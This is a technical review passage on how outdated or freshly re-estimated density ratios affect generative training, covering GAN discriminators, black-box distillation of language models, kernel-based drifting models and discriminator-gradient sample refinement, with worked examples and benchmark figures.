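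Each training iteration became about three times faster. The Fréchet video distance, a counterpart of FID for video where lower is better, fell from 115.1 for DMD with five tracker updates to 100.3, and a measure of motion rose from 4.51 to 9.29. Scores for visual quality and agreement with the prompt fell slightly. Another method with a single tracker update had a distance of 193.0, so using one update was not enough by itself to produce a low distance.

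Wu and colleagues tried four weights for the added term, from 0.05 to 0.5, and found 0.1 best overall. A smaller weight left more lag, and at 0.5 the videos stayed blurry. Because the loss and the update frequency changed together, these results don't show how many updates the original loss needs.

*DMAD* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the tracker with a discriminator that estimates log r directly on noisy images, and one D-step per G-step was enough in its experiments. The slope of this estimate gives the difference between the two scores. That difference can be much smaller than either score, so small errors in two separate estimates can overwhelm it. If the scores are 10 and 9.9 and each estimate is off by 1%, the error in the difference can be almost 0.2, while the true difference is 0.1.

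They checked this on two Gaussian mixtures with a fixed generator. The discriminator's slope had a normalised squared error of 0.144, compared with 1.539 for the difference between two learned scores. This test measured how accurate the estimates were, not how quickly they go out of date.

On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, the one-step generator of Yu and colleagues reached an FID of 1.24. The method of Yin and colleagues reached 1.51, or 1.28 after longer training. But Yu and colleagues also used a different discriminator, trained it against both real images and teacher samples, and changed how they weighted noise levels. Their ablations did not vary the number of D-steps, so the lower FID is not evidence that one D-step is better than five.

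### A frozen discriminator for language models

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests the extreme case, a discriminator that receives no further updates. The paper trains smaller language models (the students) to imitate GPT-5-Chat (the teacher) using only the teacher's written answers. The student is the generator, and the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt.

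Text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so the generator, which is the student model, cannot receive a gradient through its output. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average discriminator scores more likely.

In the frozen condition, Ye and colleagues first trained a student on the teacher's answers, then trained a discriminator against that fixed student and stopped updating it. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the new student wrote answers that scored well but no longer resembled the teacher's. Its answers ran to as many as 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test set. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

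One would expect this from a stale ratio. The frozen discriminator had learned to separate the teacher's answers from an earlier student's, and its scores were unreliable on the new kinds of answer the student later produced. The experiment compares regular updates with none, so it does not show how often to update the discriminator.

Updating the discriminator did not keep the student's answers at the teacher's length either. The best 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens per answer on the same test set, up from 322 before distillation, and Ye and colleagues excluded checkpoints whose answers were too long.

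Training the discriminator before the adversarial phase also helped. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter student's score on the main test fell from 50.8 to 49.0, below the 49.2 from training only on the teacher's answers. GPT-4o did the grading, and a score of 50 meant that it rated the student's answers as highly as its own reference answers. Doubling the size of the discriminator did not help.

### Fresh comparisons or older ones

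Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, found that the discriminator can learn from older student answers as well as the latest ones. They filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons involving older answers, without increasing the number of examples or updates. The student still learned only from new answers.

Their loss has the same form as R3GAN's, and they proved that its best score is also log r plus a constant, with a separate constant for each prompt. Mixing in older answers replaces q with a blend of current and past distributions. Suppose the teacher gives answers A and B with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), the current student with probabilities (0.2, 0.8), and the older answers are evenly split between A and B. The best score for A is then 2.01 higher than for B, compared with 2.77 when all comparisons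 are new. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores depend less on the student's current state.

Training on batches that mixed new and older comparisons improved the results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training on new comparisons alone, averaged over four test sets, for two student models and three judging models. The mixture did better in all 24 tests, but the tests shared prompts and reference answers, so they were not independent. In one training run, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once with the mixture and six times without older answers.

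The collection held 4,096 comparisons, which covered about 16 training steps, so the older answers were still fairly recent. Ma and colleagues attribute the benefit to a reduction in random error that outweighs the bias from using past students. They proved that the estimate improves whenever this condition holds, but they have only indirect evidence that it held in training.

More frequent updates may also have a disadvantage specific to this kind of reinforcement learning. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points out that, for a given average score among the student's answers to a prompt, the discriminator's loss is lowest when they all score the same. But the student learns from the differences between those scores. In a simplified simulation, a little noise easily changed the ranking of the answers once their scores were nearly equal.

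This is consistent with the proof that the best score is a log density ratio, because the proof averages over all possible teacher answers, including any that match the student's. In practice, each prompt comes with one teacher answer, and a long student answer almost never matches it. The training examples therefore provide little direct information for scoring one student answer above another, even if the discriminator is fully up to date.

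## Methods that re-estimate the ratio from every batch or keep an old estimate

The frequency of discriminator updates matters only if the discriminator keeps its parameters from one round to the next. Some methods instead compute a new ratio estimate from each batch, so the generator never learns from an outdated one. Others fit the ratio once and keep using it while the samples move. Results from these methods help separate the harm done by an outdated estimate from the harm done by an inaccurate one.

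### Drifting models

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, trained a one-step image generator without a discriminator. Each training step draws a batch of real examples and a batch of generated ones. A kernel k(x, y), which is large when x and y are close together, determines how strongly an example y acts on a generated example x. The drifting field at x is

v(x) = E_p[k(x, y)(y − x)]/E_p[k(x, y)] − E_q[k(x, y)(y − x)]/E_q[k(x, y)].

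The first term is a weighted average of the displacements from x to the real examples, and it pulls x towards them. The second is the same average for the other generated examples, and subtracting it pushes x away from them. Suppose x = 0, the real examples are at 1 and 3, another generated example is at 0.5, and k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|). The real examples pull x by 1.24, mostly because of the nearer one, and the generated example pushes it back by 0.5, so v = 0.74.

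The algorithm then treats x + v(x) as a fixed target, so no gradient passes through v, and takes a gradient step that moves the generator's output closer to it. MonoFlow's update has the same form, but its field comes from a discriminator.

When the generator matches the data, the pull and the push cancel on average. Deng and colleagues tested how much this balance matters. In a short training run on ImageNet, the balanced field gave an FID of 8.46. Making the pull 1.5 times as strong raised the FID to 41.05, and removing the push raised it to 177.14. Multiplying the field by a positive factor that varied from place to place made almost no difference (8.48). This agrees with the MonoFlow analysis, in which such a factor changes a sample's speed but not its direction.

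After full training at 256 × 256 pixels, a model that generates a compressed code, which a separate decoder turns into an image, reached an FID of 1.54, and a model that generates pixels directly reached 1.61. Lin and colleagues' adversarial generator had reached 1.94, and StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN, 2.30. The compressed-code model also had higher recall than StyleGAN-XL (0.62 against 0.53), so its images were more varied. Its lead in FID depends partly on the features used in training, because the encoder that supplied them was trained on ImageNet's class labels, as was the network that computes FID. With an encoder trained without those labels, the FID was 1.72.

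So training a strong image generator doesn't require a discriminator that persists between steps. This doesn't show that outdated ratios limited GANs' performance, since drifting models also differ from GANs in their features, loss and architecture.

### The field as the slope of a log-ratio

With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2b²)), the drifting field is a density-ratio estimate in another form. Esteban-Casadevall, Carrasco-Pollo and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Gradient Drifting Models*, give a short derivation. The gradient of this kernel with respect to x is k(x, y)(y − x)/b². The pull towards the data is therefore b² times the gradient of E_p[k(x, y)], divided by E_p[k(x, y)], which equals b²∇log p_b(x). Here p_b is the data density after blurring with Gaussian noise of standard deviation b. The push has the same form with q_b, so

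v(x) = b²[∇log p_b(x) − ∇log q_b(x)] = b²∇log(p_b(x)/q_b(x)).

The GAN generator losses have this difference of two scores in common, except that here the densities are blurred. Averages over the current batch give a new estimate at every step.

*Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* proves the corresponding result for the generator's parameters. If r̂ is the ratio of the two blurred densities estimated from a batch, and the samples inside that estimate are held fixed, the gradient of −2b²E_q[log r̂] equals the gradient of the drifting regression loss. A drifting step with a Gaussian kernel is therefore a G-step on −log r̂, the loss that follows reverse KL when the ratio is exact. The equality holds for a single step in which both losses use the same samples and kernel width. Drifting is still not equivalent to GAN training in general, because a trained discriminator may differ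 from the kernel estimate.

For the bell curves from the hand calculations, with p = N(0, 1), q = N(m, 1) and b = 1, the exact field is −m/2 everywhere. A generator that takes the full step and then recomputes the field moves from m = 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, and never passes the data mean of 0. If it kept using the first field, −0.5, it would move from 1 to 0.5, to 0 and then past the data mean to −0.5.

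Only the push goes out of date, because the data do not change during training. *DriftXpress* (Falahati, Creager and colleagues, 2026) therefore summarises the pull of the whole dataset in a compact approximation before training and recomputes only the push during training. On CIFAR-10, this processed images about six times as fast as standard drifting, and the FID fell from 5.64 to 5.14. On ImageNet, it was 2.6 times as fast, but the FID rose from 8.83 to 9.21.

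The best ImageNet models of Deng and colleagues do not fit the ratio account exactly, because they use the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖/τ). The size of this kernel's gradient is proportional to the kernel itself, but the drifting field multiplies the kernel by the distance to y. Relative to an example one unit away, the field therefore gives an example three units away three times as much weight as the gradient would. Esteban-Casadevall and colleagues replace the displacement with the kernel's gradient, which makes the field the slope of a blurred log-ratio for any differentiable kernel. In the ImageNet test, however, the original Laplacian field scored slightly better than the Gaussian one (8.46 against 9.19), so an exact log-ratio gradient is evidently not necessary for good images.

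### Noise and blur in a fresh estimate

A discriminator learns from many batches, while a drifting field is computed from only the current one. Deng and colleagues compare their drifting field with the similar field that a discriminator learns in Coulomb GAN. They note that the learned field has little random error but is biased when the discriminator lags behind the generator. The drifting field avoids this bias but has more random error.

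The noise measurably worsens the FID. With 64 real and 64 generated examples of each class in a batch, the FID was 8.46. It rose to 11.82 with eight of each and more classes to keep the batch the same size, and to 20.43 with 64 generated examples but only one real example per class.

Noise also grows quickly with the number of dimensions, which is probably why drifting works poorly on raw images. Deng and colleagues could not train a working ImageNet model without a feature encoder, a separate network that converts images into features before the kernel compares them. On CIFAR-10, *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* reports an FID of 124.94 for drifting in pixel space. There, the kernel's log-ratio distinguished real images from generated ones hardly better than guessing, even though the generated images were obviously poor. Varying the kernel's width setting over a thousandfold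 range did not help, and FID never fell below 134 in 10,000 steps.

The pixel-space kernel estimate is fully up to date but barely separates the two sets, whereas the discriminators that Arjovsky and Bottou trained were nearly perfect.

Unlimited data would remove the noise but not the blur. Stéphanovitch and Aamari (2026), in *Convergence rates for generative drifting flows*, studied drifting with exact averages, in a space that wraps around at its edges. Suppose the target is uniform and the generator's density has a small ripple that repeats n times across the space. With a Gaussian kernel of width b, the ripple shrinks at the rate

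b²n² exp(−b²n²/2).

For b = 1, the rate is 0.61 when n = 1 but only 0.00009 when n = 5, so the finer ripple takes about 6,500 times as long to remove because the kernel blurs it away before the field can correct it. With a Laplacian kernel of the same nominal width in one dimension, the rates are 0.5 and 0.074, so the finer ripple takes only about seven times as long.

They turned this calculation into lower bounds for the full, nonlinear process. Let β measure the smoothness of the target's log-density, d the number of dimensions and t the training time. For the worst-case target, the reverse KL divergence cannot fall faster than (log t)^(−β) with a Gaussian kernel, or about t^(−2β/(d+1)) with a Laplacian one. If β = 1 and t is large, halving the Gaussian bound requires squaring the training time, while halving the Laplacian bound in nine dimensions requires training for about 32 times as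 long. Training on a particular target may converge much faster.

Stéphanovitch and Aamari also proved that Gaussian drifting is not steepest descent on any smooth measure of the difference between q and p, so the usual convergence theorems for steepest descent do not apply. Esteban-Casadevall and colleagues show that their field gives the steepest decrease of reverse KL between the blurred densities, but only if it moves the blurred samples, and the algorithm moves the original ones.

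The proposed remedy averages fields with many kernel widths and gives more weight to the narrow ones. With a continuous range of widths, the divergence falls exponentially if the target is smooth and close to a uniform or standard normal distribution. A finite set of widths has no such guarantee. Deng and colleagues had already combined three widths on ImageNet, but this improved the FID only to 8.46, from 8.67 with the best single width. Their encoder's features at several scales may already expose much of the fine detail.

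### Training the encoder alongside the generator

A good encoder makes the kernel estimate much more informative. In short ImageNet runs, a larger encoder with more training, including some on class labels, lowered the FID from 8.46 to 3.36. But Deng and colleagues keep the encoder frozen while the generator learns, so the generator could develop faults that the encoder does not detect. They point out that an adaptive encoder could detect such faults but "would reintroduce adversarial training".

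*Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* takes that step. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Encoder step: with the generator fixed, compute the kernel log-ratio of each real and generated example in the encoder's features. Treat this number as a classifier's score, and update the encoder to reduce the ordinary classification loss.
2. Generator step: with the encoder fixed, draw new batches, compute the drifting field in the encoder's features and move the generator's outputs along it.

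The encoder step is a discriminator step in which the discriminator consists of an encoder and a kernel. The experiments used one encoder step per generator step, the same schedule as the original GAN.

However, only the encoder's measure of distance can go out of date, because the ratio still comes from the current batch. Once the generator matches the data, the field averages to zero for any encoder, however old. An outdated discriminator can still have a slope at that point, and in the Dirac-GAN this slope moves the generator past the data.

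Learning the encoder from scratch lowered FID by about 82–95% relative to pixel-space drifting on three sets of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, FID fell from 124.94 to 12.81, compared with 28.59 for SNGAN, an older GAN with spectral normalisation. The method also did far better than pixel-space drifting when both had the same training time. Pretrained encoders still gave better results. Falahati and colleagues reached an FID of 5.64 with standard drifting in the features of a frozen pretrained encoder.

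The table shows the best CIFAR-10 scores within 10,000 steps.

| Space for the kernel | Control on the field | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | none | 150.49 |
| Pixels | velocity clipping | 126.33 |
| Learned features | none | 27.41 |
| Learned features | spectral normalisation of the encoder | 31.82 |
| Learned features | velocity clipping | 21.57 |

Velocity clipping shortens any field vector longer than a chosen limit without changing its direction. In learned features, the best limit was 0.005, although the typical vector had a length of about 0.7 early in training. This limit greatly shortened nearly every vector, so the generator learned almost entirely from the field's direction. Since clipping improved the FID, the estimated direction was probably more reliable than the estimated length.

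Another test kept a conventional discriminator from batch to batch and used its gradient as the drifting field. The results were much worse than with a persistent encoder. SNGAN also keeps its discriminator across batches and trained successfully, so keeping a learned ratio does not always cause failure. The poor results may instead come from how this test converted the discriminator's output into a field.

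### Refining samples with a ratio that never changes

Ansari, Ang and Soh (2020), in *Refining Deep Generative Models via Discriminator Gradient Flow*, kept an old ratio deliberately. They took trained GANs and used the discriminators, which people normally discard after training, to improve individual samples. For reverse KL, the method moves a sample by repeating

x ← x + η∇log r̂(x) + √(2γη) ξ,

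where η is a small step size, ξ is standard normal noise and γ controls the amount of noise. (Ansari and colleagues call this divergence KL because they write the ratio as q/p.) Other divergences change the weight on the slope.

Refitting the discriminator after every step would take a lot of computation, and Ansari and colleagues used the original discriminator throughout, calling it a "stale estimate". As with the bell curves, an unchanged ratio can move samples past the data, so the method relies on starting close to the data and stopping in time. Ansari and colleagues left open when to stop and how to update the ratio efficiently.

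Refinement with the old ratio estimate worked well in two dimensions. For a GAN trained on a grid of 25 Gaussians, it raised the share of samples within four standard deviations of a peak from 26.5% to 89.5%. When the method changed image pixels directly, errors accumulated from step to step and produced visible artefacts.

Ansari and colleagues then moved the generator's random input z instead of the image:

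z ← z + η∇_z log r̂(G(z)) + √(2γη) ξ.

If G maps different inputs to different images, the ratio of the ideal density of z to its actual density equals p/q at G(z), because G rescales both densities by the same factor. Real generators may not meet this condition, so the formula is an approximation. The change probably helped because every refined image is still an output of the generator, so it stays close to the kind of image the discriminator was trained on. Changing pixels freely can produce images unlike any in the discriminator's training data.

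The table shows FID before and after refinement with reverse KL. STL-10 is another set of small photographs.

| Dataset | GAN | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SN-ResNet-GAN | 14.10 | 9.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | SN-DCGAN, non-saturating loss | 20.90 | 15.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | WGAN-GP | 28.37 | 24.68 |
| STL-10 | SN-DCGAN, non-saturating loss | 41.86 | 34.60 |
| STL-10 | WGAN-GP | 51.50 | 39.07 |

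Every model improved, which is good evidence that an old ratio remains useful for short moves. The WGAN-GP rows also show that refinement does not require an accurate ratio, since a Wasserstein critic does not estimate log r, but following its gradient still improved the images.

The same experiments include a way to repair an outdated ratio. Suppose a discriminator has learned p/q₁ for one generator, and we need the ratio for another generator with density q₂. Then

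p/q₂ = (p/q₁) × (q₁/q₂).

A classifier can learn the second factor from the two generators' samples, without real data. In the two-outcome example, the old ratio is (1.2, 0.8), and the second factor, which corrects for the move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45), is (0.91, 1.11). Their product is (1.09, 0.89), the correct new ratio.

Ansari and colleagues applied this to models that have no discriminator of their own, using one from a GAN. On CIFAR-10, the FID of Glow, a normalising flow, fell from 100.5 to 79.0, and the FID of a variational autoencoder fell from 129.5 to 116.0. Using the GAN's ratio without the correction also helped, but less. That difference is fairly direct evidence that fitting the ratio to the wrong q worsens the results.

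### Generating images from noise

In *Generative Modeling with Flow-Guided Density Ratio Learning*, Heng, Ansari and Soh (2023) asked whether a fixed ratio could turn noise into images without a generator network. Noise starts farther from the data than a GAN's samples do, but in theory a fixed ratio is sometimes enough. They proved that if the starting distribution is uniform and γ = 1, the samples eventually settle into a distribution with the same highest peak as p. For reverse KL, their argument implies that the samples settle into p itself.

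This works because a uniform density has zero slope, so the slope of the old log-ratio is the score of the data. The added noise spreads the samples out, as the generator's constantly changing score otherwise would. For example, if p = N(0, 1) and the starting density is uniform, the slope of the log-ratio is −x, which moves samples toward zero from both sides. If the starting density is N(1, 1), the slope is −1 everywhere, so the samples keep moving left regardless of the added noise.

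The result assumes an exact ratio. To test a learned one, Heng and colleagues trained a small network on two Gaussians in the plane, each with a variance of 0.1 in every direction. When the centres were (0, 0) and (1, 1), samples from the first Gaussian reached the second in 15 steps. When the second was centred at (6, 6) instead, the samples had not reached it after 400 steps, and further steps took them farther away.

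The KL divergence is 10 nats in the first case and 360 in the second. Rhodes and colleagues found that classifiers often begin to fail at 20 nats. The two Gaussians have the same shape, so the exact log-ratio has a constant slope that points from one centre to the other. An exact ratio would therefore have moved the samples in the right direction even if it was old. The estimate failed because there was a lack of training samples between the two distributions (a "density chasm"), not because it was old.

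On images, the ratio's training loss diverged early when the starting distribution was uniform or Gaussian noise. Heng and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between the starting distribution and the data by starting from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the training images, which reproduces their common colours and rough outlines, but the loss still diverged.

Flow-guided density ratio learning addresses this problem by changing the samples used to train the ratio estimate. Each training step draws samples from the simple starting distribution and moves them 100 steps using the current estimate. It then updates the estimate to distinguish the moved samples from real images. As the estimate improves, the moved samples get closer to the data, which makes the comparison harder and more informative. With this method, the samples in the example with the target at (6, 6) reached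 the target.

The ratio is therefore fixed only during each run of 100 steps. Between runs, the method alternates like a GAN, but the same network estimates the ratio and produces the samples.

On CIFAR-10 the method reached an FID of 22.28, slightly better than two earlier methods that also move samples by steepest descent on a divergence (23.70 and 24.60). SNGAN had reached 21.70, and DDPM, an early diffusion model, 3.17. Starting from uniform noise instead of the fitted Gaussian raised the FID to 30.23 despite 20% more training, so the Gaussian helped, though it was not sufficient alone. The method also reached an FID of 17.77 on CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels and produced recognisable images of churches at 128 × 128.

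Training used runs of 100 steps, but the FID was lowest when generation took 120. Heng and colleagues explain the extra 20 steps as refinement of the kind Ansari and colleagues had used. At the end of training, the estimate approximates the ratio for samples that have already moved 100 steps. The first 100 steps of generation therefore apply the estimate to samples it was not fitted to, and the last 20 apply it to samples close to the distribution it was fitted to.
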